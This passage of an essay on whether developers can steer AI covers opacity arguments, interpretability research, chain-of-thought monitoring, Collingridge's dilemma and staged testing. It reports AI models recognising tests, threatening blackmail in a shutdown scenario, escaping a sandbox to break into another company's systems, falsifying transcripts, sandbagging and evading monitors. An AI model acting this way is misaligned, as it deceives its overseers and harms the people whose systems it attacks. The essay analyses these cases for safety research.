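Governments have restrained some technologies for decades, though giving something up is harder than redirecting research. One example is the testing of nuclear weapons in the open air, which had spread radioactive fallout around the world by the early 1960s. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and no country has done so since.

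Public fear of fallout gave politicians a reason to agree, but the restraint lasted for more practical reasons. Governments could detect an atmospheric explosion from far away, so cheating was hard to hide. They could also keep developing weapons by testing underground, and the treaty left none of its members at a serious disadvantage.

Governments also phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In the 1970s chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, countries agreed to stop producing them, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so countries gained little by staying out. A fund helped poorer countries with the cost. In 2018 scientists reported that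 emissions of one of the gases were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

Both cases had substitutes, as a determinist will point out, in underground tests and other refrigerants. But the new refrigerants were partly a result of the restraint. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when further regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely again. Governments could act before a cheap alternative existed, because the expectation of a rule gave companies a reason to develop one.

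Neither case meets the conditions that Barnett and colleagues set, because neither technology offered an overwhelming advantage that nothing else could provide. The test ban did not even stop the arms race. In both cases, governments could detect cheating and made it easy to comply. Limits on AI would be harder to check than a ban on atmospheric explosions, since a data centre can look much the same from outside whatever its computers are doing.

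The ability to coordinate can also change. Determinists draw their examples from centuries in which societies had few means of making agreements and checking that others kept them. Nobody in 1800 could have measured a trace gas over another continent or run a fund that paid other countries to change their refrigerators. A civilisation that became better at acting together might refuse technologies that earlier ones could not. This may not happen, or it may happen only after competition has made some choices very hard to reverse. But past failures of coordination are weaker evidence about the future if the ability to coordinate is improving.

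### Whether anyone knows enough to choose

People might have the power to redirect a technology and still choose badly. In 1964, a few years after building the first laser, Theodore Maiman called it "a solution seeking a problem". Lasers later became essential to telecommunications, surgery and supermarket checkouts. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, uses this example in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* to argue that governments should not try to direct AI towards helping workers, because legislators are unlikely to foresee the uses of an invention better than its inventor.

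The essay responds to economists who worry about "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without raising productivity much. A company that automates a task normally saves money, which it can use to expand, cut prices or pay its remaining staff more. Each of these creates demand for work elsewhere. A supermarket self-checkout may save too little for that, because customers do the cashier's job themselves.

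EIG doubts that a government could identify such technologies in advance. It would have to predict whether workers will use an AI tool for help or lose their tasks to it, and how much more a company will produce with it. New jobs may appear at a supplier or a customer instead of at the company. The government would also need to know which later inventions the tool will make possible. Regulators may come to depend on the largest AI companies for technical advice, and those companies could use the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

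When AT&T replaced its telephone operators with mechanical switches, many women lost their jobs. Years later they were less likely to be working, and those who found work often earned less. But younger women found other jobs, and the mechanical switches led to the digital ones that modern telecommunications depend on. EIG concludes that governments should help the workers who lose out and not interfere with the technology.

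Economists who favour steering reply that leaving the technology alone is not neutral. Daron Acemoglu, who worked with Linn on the drug study, argues that the American tax system already encourages automation because it taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz add that compensating people who lose from a new technology is costly and often doesn't happen. In that case, a society may do better with a technology that produces slightly less but leaves workers better paid. The telephone operators fit their argument, since nobody compensated them for their losses.

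EIG accepts that governments were crucial to the early internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines. It distinguishes funding research from managing how a technology interacts with markets. But the American vaccine policies worked through markets, as fuel taxes do, and neither the policies nor the taxes required officials to know which invention would succeed. A government that taxes fuel can let carmakers find out whether batteries or hydrogen works better.

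EIG's objection is therefore strong against a regulator who approves or blocks AI products according to their effect on jobs. It is weaker against broad incentives, but these need something a government can measure and tax, and helpfulness to workers is much harder to measure than litres of petrol. Taxing labour less and software more would avoid judging each product and make companies somewhat keener to employ people. It would also raise the price of software that helps those people do their jobs, so it might reduce how much AI companies use without making them choose the kind that helps workers.

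## The view that steering requires understanding

Some people argue that AI developers cannot really steer the technology without understanding how it works. Fuel taxes moved carmakers' research towards cleaner cars, and no official had to know which invention would succeed. But the engineers who designed an electric motor knew how it worked and could predict what it would do in a customer's car. AI developers know much less about the mechanisms inside their systems.

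The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the race for superintelligent AI, takes this view furthest. Its memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* collects early signs of the problem. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue for the view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and conclude that a superintelligent AI made with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

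### The argument in steps

Without its most dramatic conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems are grown, not designed, because their mechanisms form during training.
2. Many different mechanisms would produce the same behaviour in every test that the developers run.
3. Mechanisms that agree in every test can behave differently in new conditions.
4. So a maker who sees only behaviour cannot know what they have built or where it will lead.

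Hardly anyone in the field disputes that AI systems are grown. Amodei credits the phrase "grown more than they are built" to his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. MIRI stresses that when something goes wrong, developers who don't know the cause can only patch the symptoms, as xAI did when its chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks. But the comparison with growing also has a more hopeful side, because, as Amodei points out, a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, which determine roughly where the plant grows. Gardeners did this successfully for thousands of years without knowing what a cell was.

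Tests leave many mechanisms possible. Suppose a system approves or rejects loans based on ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which can combine in 2^10, or 1,024, ways. If a developer tests 1,000 of these combinations and gets the right answer every time, 24 remain untested, so 2^24 different rules, almost 17 million, would have passed. A chatbot can receive far more inputs than anyone could test.

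More tests of the same kind would not separate two rules that both pass them. If rules A and B are each certain to pass, then by Bayes' theorem

P(A | passed) / P(B | passed) = P(A) / P(B).

The tests don't change the developer's relative confidence in A and B. To change it, the developer needs a test on which A and B differ, evidence from inside the system, or a reason to think that training produces one more often than the other.

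But this is true of every technology and every prediction from experience. Nobody has tested a bridge under every possible arrangement of lorries. Most of the 17 million loan rules are also absurd, and training does not pick among them at random. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third step, which requires that the mechanisms training actually tends to produce differ from what the maker wanted in conditions that matter.

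Yudkowsky and Soares defend this step with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving children, and it gave them a taste for sweet food, which was a good guide to energy when the sweetest foods available were fruit and honey. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Nobody watching early humans eat fruit could have distinguished a desire for energy from a desire for sweetness. The difference became visible only when people were clever enough to create new conditions.

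The analogy shows that such a divergence can happen, but it is weaker evidence that AI training will produce a disastrous one. AI developers can adjust the next round of training if they notice a divergence in time, whereas natural selection had no developer to notice that people liked the wrong thing and correct it.

### If the differences are rare

The main objection is that different mechanisms may behave differently only in rare conditions. A chatbot might contain a strange rule that gives the same answers as the intended one in all but one conversation in a million. Its makers would be wrong about how it worked, but they could still predict its behaviour well enough for most purposes.

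Testing can put an upper limit on the rate of such failures. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. After n tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. With three million clean tests, that limit is about one in a million. At that rate, a company with 100 million conversations a day could still have 100 failures a day, but it might find and fix many of them before they did much harm.

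This calculation holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. If a system behaves differently because it is being tested, a failure that never appears in three million tests could be common outside them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, they wrote that they suspected they were being tested in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the examined sessions in which people used OpenAI's coding agent for real work.

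A model can suspect it is being tested without misbehaving, and OpenAI has some evidence that test results still carry over to real use. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI accepts that it cannot put a model in every possible situation, but reports that models that scored better on one of its tests also tended to behave better in real use. Models that often reasoned about how they were being judged respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, whereas a model that behaved well only for its examiners would be expected to respect them less often.

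These results concern systems that people can still correct. Yudkowsky and Soares are most worried about a system powerful enough to resist correction, and developers cannot safely sample how a system behaves once it has that power. The objection from rarity doesn't resolve this worry, because a condition that occurs only once could still be decisive. The argument from opacity shows that passing tests cannot settle whether such a system would resist, but it doesn't show that the system would. People are left to rely on their prior views of what training tends to produce.

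### A milder version

Amodei draws a more limited conclusion from the same opacity. He thinks that developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms struggle to predict harmful behaviour and therefore to rule it out. For example, users can trick a model into giving dangerous information, and its makers can discover each trick only by trying it. Developers can still take precautions against harm they cannot predict. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

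Opacity also makes a danger hard to prove. In 2025 Amodei thought nobody had solid real-world evidence of AI systems deceiving people to gain power. He understood why some people found the theoretical arguments compelling and others found them laughable. If researchers could see a deceptive plan inside a model, they could settle some of these disputes and perhaps persuade governments to act. So understanding would help people coordinate as well as help engineers make repairs.

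Amodei treats understanding as a matter of degree and thinks each advance makes it easier to find a model's faults. But he overstates how unusual the problem is when he calls our ignorance of how these models work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". People built steam engines before there was a science of thermodynamics, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr has described many other techniques that worked before anyone knew why.

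The argument is also about what a system will do, so it needs a further step to support a conclusion about the long-run direction of AI. A government can use a fuel tax, for example, to change which products companies build without knowing how any of them works. The mechanisms inside AI systems matter more to the long run if those systems help to design their successors, because an undetected fault in one could then affect many later ones. Jack Clark (2025), another co-founder of Anthropic, described an early form of such help in *Import AI 431*, writing that AI systems were beginning to write non-trivial parts of the code for the tools and training systems of future models.

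### Features and circuits

Researchers studying the inside of neural networks at first hoped that each neuron, or processing unit, would represent one thing. Some neurons in image models seemed to. Amodei describes a car detector that responded when wheel detectors below it were active. But most neurons in language models responded to many unrelated words.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents concepts by combinations of neurons. With 512 neurons, a network that used one neuron for each concept could represent only 512 concepts, but the same neurons form 130,816 different pairs. A feature is a pattern of activity across neurons that corresponds to a concept a person can recognise. To find features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity x as a sum of a few patterns from a very long list:

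x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern, its a measures how strongly that pattern is present, and at any moment nearly all the a's are zero. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its older models, including one for hedging or hesitating. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3% of them.

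Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and watch what changes. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A circuit is a group of features that together carry out steps of a computation. For example, when researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" led to "Austin".

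This work became harder as researchers examined the features more closely. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams produced different lists of features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. Features generally worked no better than simpler methods when researchers tried to use them for practical jobs such as lie detection.

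### Finding a planted flaw

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could find a fault in a model without being told what it was. One team trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that developers use to score answers. Four other teams investigated it. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, some with the help of interpretability tools. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

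This supports the view that evidence from behaviour alone can be insufficient. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so it is unclear how much looking inside the network helped them. They also knew there was something to find, and other people had planted the flaw.

A newer method has reduced the dependence on training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in ordinary sentences and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Leaving out too much makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions, although it doesn't directly reward true ones. When AI agents were tested on investigating a deliberately flawed model, agents with this tool outperformed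 agents without it, and they could succeed even without the model's training data.

### Words that a model has not written

Anthropic's researchers went on to look for internal activity that would make a model more likely to use a particular word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which they published in July 2026, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. If h is the activity at one of the middle layers and h_final the activity at the last layer, the researchers calculate

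J = E[∂h_final/∂h].

The derivative measures how a small change in the middle of the network affects the end, for the current word and all later ones. The researchers average it over a thousand passages to get J, which captures a pattern's usual effect rather than its role in one sentence. They then multiply the model's present activity by J and convert the result into a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are the ones this activity tends to make the model produce, now or later, even if none of them appears in the answer.

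The researchers altered these patterns to check that they affect the model's answers. They asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered six instead of eight.

They also applied the lens to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Without intervention, Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, concludes that the original good behaviour may have depended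 partly on recognising the test.

This is unusually direct evidence for the argument from opacity. A model that refuses to blackmail anyone and one that refuses only when a scene looks staged would get the same perfect score. The evidence is not conclusive, because suppressing patterns puts a network into a state that may never occur in normal use. But it does suggest that developers can learn something important about a network without explaining all of it, since they could tell two possible mechanisms apart by examining one small part.

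However, the patterns the lens detects account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and in its basic form the lens finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. Multi-step reasoning almost disappeared when the researchers removed these patterns, so an elaborate plan would probably leave traces in them, but a harmful habit that required no such reasoning might not. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, independently reproduced some of the findings on a different model.

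The same research produced a new way to steer. The researchers trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, not on how it did the task. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in their tests, and suppressing the patterns that this training had added largely undid the improvement. Knowledge of the mechanism had suggested an intervention that worked. But Amodei had argued that interpretability should serve as an independent check, like an exam that students haven't seen, and that developers should hesitate to train on its results. If training fills a model's internal activity with words such as "honest", finding those words there is weaker evidence that the model is honest.

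### Progress towards the 2027 target

Amodei set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Researchers can now detect some problems. Besides the work on planted flaws, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, is accompanied by an internal signal that simple detectors can pick up at scale. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

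Finding "most" problems is a much harder standard to meet, because nobody knows how many problems a commercial model has, so nobody can calculate what share a tool has found. Researchers who plant ten flaws and find nine know that they missed one, but planted flaws can stand in for natural ones only if the two leave similar traces.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that neural networks had always been easier to interpret than researchers thought. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With newer AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. He thinks that researchers mistook related meanings for unrelated ones. For example, a famous neuron that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars may simply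 detect pointed shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* gives his preliminary estimate for a larger, newer model as nearly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

Nanda called the work interesting but thought that it defined a single meaning too loosely. He also doubts that researchers can be sure they have fully described what each neuron does, since one that looks harmless might combine with others to do harm. Even if Cammarata is right, his work explains individual neurons, and researchers would still have to work out what millions of them do together over a long task.

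The largest teams have become less ambitious about complete explanations. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that most existing techniques struggled with large models that act over many steps in complex settings. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The tools are now useful enough that companies use them in real investigations. But nothing published by early December 2026 showed that they could reliably find most problems, and the change of priorities suggests that full understanding will not come soon.

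### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. These are easier to examine than a model's internal activity, and a person or another AI system can read them for signs of trouble. But they are only a partial record of the model's reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints that changed their answers to test questions. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

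A partial record can still be valuable. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no mention of interpretability in OpenAI's report or in that of METR, an outside research organisation. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those it evaluated. Yet OpenAI believes that its usual monitoring of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

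This evidence is becoming less dependable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information and had more control over what it wrote. Forkast, a news site, reports that a measure of that control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

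OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These results are encouraging, but fewer flags could mean that a model misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to spot. A developer needs other evidence to tell which is true, and OpenAI itself calls for methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

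The trend has continued in newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only a record of actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI published neither the number of cases nor an explanation, and that in other experiments the reasoning helped monitors catch problems.

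Makers have some choice about how readable their systems are. Astra uses a looped design, which passes activity through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed did not necessarily blame this design for Astra's results, but they feared that other companies would copy and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, wants an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. If readable designs are less efficient, a standard would also keep the companies that use them from losing ground to rivals.

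## The view that testing and correction are enough

Makers who cannot explain a technology may still direct it if they measure the results and change course when the results are bad. Breeders and doctors worked this way for centuries. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, gave the best-known argument for this view in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

### Collingridge's dilemma

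To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology. Collingridge thought this seldom happens. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what to change. By the time they can see the effects, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today people know about the harm, but so much depends on cars that changing their design means changing many other things too.

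Most people who tried to escape this dilemma sought better predictions. Collingridge considered that hopeless for a new technology and recommended making decisions that are easy to correct. He meant decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where the mistake does only minor damage that is also quick and cheap to repair.

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe what this means in practice. People should keep several options open, prefer many small units to a few enormous ones, and choose whatever has low fixed costs when they can't tell how much a mistake would cost to fix. Collingridge's examples of what to avoid included nuclear power and the American space shuttle, which took years to build and tied up a lot of money. A utility that orders ten small power stations can stop after the third if demand is lower than expected and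 still use those three, but it gets no electricity from a half-built nuclear power station.

A maker can test and correct a technology without knowing how it works. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can even replace it for every customer overnight, which a carmaker can't do with its cars.

Croy's main objection is that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires predicting how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, since nobody had the instruments or knew they would need them. Collingridge answered that people can judge how flexible a technology is by looking at the technology alone. But they can't judge that way whether the flexibility is worth its price, and a developer racing to find a cure for AIDS may reasonably accept less of it.

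Croy thinks people can usually predict some of a technology's effects. In 1990, for example, they could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. He would use such partial knowledge to decide how much flexibility to build in, and would make sure at least some of the alternatives under development were easy to correct. This seems right, and it means correction reduces the need for prediction without removing it. An AI developer still has to guess which failures would be disastrous to know where to look hardest.

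AI may also be an unusually difficult case. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later article about the dilemma, lists kinds of technology whose risks people have struggled to manage. A general-purpose chatbot fits two of these kinds, because its effects depend strongly on how people and institutions respond and its capabilities are broad and poorly defined.

### From written intentions to retraining

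AI companies have turned this approach into a routine. They write down how a model should behave, train it towards that description and test it. They then release it in stages, watch what happens and retrain it.

OpenAI has published the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, since 2024. It contains a few hard rules that nobody outside the company can override and many defaults that customers can change. For example, the model should refuse to help with a bomb, but it should usually make fun of a user who asks it to. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document is mainly for people, and it usually describes behaviour the company expects to achieve within about three months. Readers can use it to tell whether a surprising answer is a fault or a deliberate choice.

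In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, written primarily for the models themselves. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) include a few absolute prohibitions in *Claude's Constitution*, but they mostly explain the reasons for the behaviour they want. They hope that a model which has learned the reasons will act well in situations no rule covers.

Writing a document does not change a model's weights, so developers have to turn it into training material. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models generate some of this material, including conversations in which the constitution is relevant, suitable replies and rankings of possible replies. A model that its makers do not understand therefore helps turn their intentions into data used to train its successor, and somebody has to check that the data reflects those intentions.

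Developers then test the result. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of scenarios for measuring how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI gives four reasons why the models still fall short. Training may lag behind the latest version of the Spec, or may accidentally teach something that contradicts it. Some situations arise only when huge numbers of people use a model. And a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then fail in new situations.

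Since tests before release can miss the last two problems, developers treat release as part of the testing. OpenAI was more cautious in 2019, when it initially held back GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* now favours "iterative deployment", in which the company learns from each system how to make the next one safe. This assumes that AI improves gradually, because lessons from one model might not apply to a much more capable successor.

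OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example of this routine. The company had trained a model to work on long tasks. When a limited number of staff used it, it failed in ways that the tests before release had not revealed, so OpenAI paused access. Its researchers built new tests from the failures. They also found that models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and when they trained the model to remember better, it stayed within its limits for longer. They added a monitor that follows each task throughout and can pause it, and then restored limited access. OpenAI reports that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

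This is the company's account of its own success, but it is a good example of steering without much understanding. The researchers noticed a pattern in the model's behaviour, changed the training and got more of what they wanted, without needing to know which weights stored the instructions.

Retraining can also have side effects. Askell and colleagues think that training Claude to follow even a narrow rule often has broad effects on its behaviour. Their example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this does not help the person. Claude might learn from this rule to put protecting itself ahead of helping the user, and do so in conversations unrelated to emotions. A developer who corrects one fault therefore has to test for others.

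### Models that accept correction

The method also fails if a model resists correction. Collingridge applied the word "corrigible" to decisions, and Askell and colleagues use it for a model that does not undermine legitimate attempts to stop or retrain it. Such a model may object openly and refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it must not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape.

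They defend this priority by comparing four cases. If a model has good values and accepts correction, people lose very little by being able to correct it. If it has bad values and accepts correction, they can prevent a disaster. If it has good values but resists correction, things may turn out well, but only by luck. If it has bad values and resists correction, the result could be catastrophic.

The argument is persuasive about what developers should aim for, but developers have to instil both good values and acceptance of correction with the same imprecise training. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both will happen only 1% of the time. If a single flaw in training causes both, they could happen together 10% of the time, and the second safeguard would add no protection.

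### Human intentions at every layer

Martin Hilbert, who studies communication and computational social science at the University of California, Davis, thinks human intentions run through the whole of machine learning. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, an article in the journal PNAS, divides the process into five layers:

- Someone chooses the objective that training will pursue.
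- A developer selects the data and shapes the model's behaviour.
- A company decides who will use the model, for what purpose and with what safeguards.
- A user writes a prompt.
- Users and operators watch for harm after release and correct it.

Somebody must choose an objective before training can begin. Even in "unsupervised" learning, where people don't label the examples, a researcher decides what the system should minimise or reconstruct. Hilbert argues that surprising behaviour also results from such choices. The only exception would be a machine that replaced its goals with ones unconnected to any human input, and he believes that no such machine exists.

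Hilbert wants to help courts decide who should pay for harm. In his example, a chatbot that searches the web does not connect a prompt about a school shooting with later searches for a particular school's map and local gun shops. If the company that designed the chat interface had cut the model's memory between turns, Hilbert would hold that company more responsible than the one that trained the model.

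But people can be responsible for an outcome they did not control. In Hilbert's own comparison, a parent who teaches a 15-year-old to drive cannot fully control the car, even from the passenger seat, but is still liable for a crash. Courts need to establish that a kind of harm was foreseeable, whereas steering requires a choice that moves the outcome in the intended direction.

In one of Hilbert's cases, American health systems used an algorithm to decide which patients should get extra care. Its designers chose past spending as a proxy for medical need, and as a result Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. The bias came from a human decision, but the designers did not steer towards it. Tracing it to that decision shows where they could intervene, by choosing a better proxy. Makers can use Hilbert's layers to find where their choices enter, but they still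 have to find out what those choices do.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The manufacturer of a die doesn't choose which number comes up, but does choose the odds. Controlling the odds can be enough to steer the results. A casino cannot control any single spin of a roulette wheel but still makes money reliably. However, the casino can calculate its odds from the shape of the wheel, while an AI developer doesn't know the odds it has shaped and has to estimate them from samples of the model's output.

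### What 10,000 clean tests show

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A developer who runs 10,000 clean tests therefore cannot rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures if people then used the model a billion times. This is an upper limit, and the true number might be zero. To bring the limit down to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need about three billion clean tests, which is three times the number of uses.

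Staged release makes the problem much more manageable. If n uses pass without a failure and the next stage is k times as large, the developer can expect at most about

(3/n) × kn = 3k

failures in it. Going straight from 10,000 tests to a billion uses multiplies the scale by 100,000, which gives the 300,000 failures. If each stage is only ten times larger than the last, the limit is about 30 failures per stage, and the developer can stop to fix the fault when the first ones appear. Five such steps lead from 10,000 tests to a billion uses. But a retrained model is a different model, so strictly speaking the developer has to start counting again after each correction. Companies that release a new model every few months may never complete the count.

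### The four conditions

This reasoning holds only if people can see errors, reverse them, and correct them faster than they spread, and if tests resemble real use. Collingridge's definition of an easily corrected decision covers the first three conditions. Tests also need to be realistic because developers want to catch the worst errors before they harm anyone.

People can often see errors in a system they cannot explain. Hilbert cites an analysis of 151 independent audits of algorithms, which found that about 8–10% of the algorithms' recommendations were potentially harmful. The auditors did not need to know how the algorithms worked. But if reviewers notice only one failure in ten, 10,000 tests with no observed failures rule out only failure rates above 3 in 1,000. A billion uses could then contain three million failures.

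Some errors are hard to recognise even for someone reading the conversation. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert calculates that this is 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users. The company can count these signs, but it can't tell from the count how many of these people would have been ill anyway, how many the chatbot made worse and how many it helped. To learn that, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who didn't use it.

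An error is easiest to reverse when it is a bad answer on a company's own servers. A company that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Code that a faulty model wrote stays in customers' products after the company has replaced the model, and nobody can reverse a death. Askell and colleagues write that humanity doesn't have to get everything right but does have to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". They therefore prohibit a few things absolutely, such as serious help with a biological weapon, instead of waiting to learn from experience. In effect, they admit that trial and error is not enough for the worst cases, although the developers still depend on training to make a model obey the prohibitions.

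The speed of correction matters because failures accumulate until someone fixes the cause. If a model fails 3 times in 10,000 and people use it 10 million times a day, it fails 3,000 times a day. Finding and fixing the fault in a day instead of a month reduces the total from 90,000 failures to 3,000. AI agents can also do a lot before anyone intervenes. According to Hilbert, investigators of the attack on Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from a campaign that lasted four and a half days.

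Hilbert thinks competition pushes companies to release models early and learn from what happens. He wants companies to have a strong duty to watch for harm and compensate people quickly, because the public bears the risks of this kind of testing. Such a duty would also give companies a financial reason to correct errors sooner.

Making tests resemble real use is probably the hardest condition to meet. Hilbert cites an estimate that a full-length prompt to GPT-4 could take about 10^640,000 forms. Testers would not need to try them all if they could sample at random, just as pollsters can learn a lot about a country from a few thousand randomly chosen people. But testers cannot sample conversations that have not happened yet, and users bring new requests as a model becomes more capable.

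Short tests can miss failures that appear in longer tasks. If a model breaks a rule in one step out of every 10,000 on average, a 100-step test has about a 1% chance of revealing it, while a 10,000-step task has about a 63% chance of including at least one violation. These figures assume that the risk is the same at every step, but OpenAI's models forgot instructions as tasks went on. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the kind and length of the tasks a model will do. Even a test that matches both may mislead if the model recognises it as a test.

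### Who decides what counts as an error

Correction moves a product towards whatever the people correcting it think is right. OpenAI has often changed the Model Spec in response to public feedback, but its own staff approve the final text. Askell and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that a model which always submitted to its developers would be only as good as the developers' interests.

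Collingridge wanted outsiders to have power over these decisions. Genus and Stirling describe his ideal as trial and error among groups with different interests, each of which could veto a decision. He distrusted experts who faced little independent criticism. In the 1930s, for instance, a scientist named Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Taking more measurements would not have exposed the mistake as long as people used his limit to decide which lead levels were worrying.

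Collingridge also thought competition makes correction harder, because rivals all trying to perfect the same design stop exploring others. An AI company could fix thousands of faults in its chatbot without anyone finding out whether a different kind of product would have served people better.

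## How much of a developer's intention reaches a trained AI system

A company can decide exactly how it wants a chatbot to behave, train it and still get different behavior. OpenAI has described two such failures in enough detail to trace them from intention to repair, but it hasn't published the training records behind its accounts.

### Flattery in April 2025

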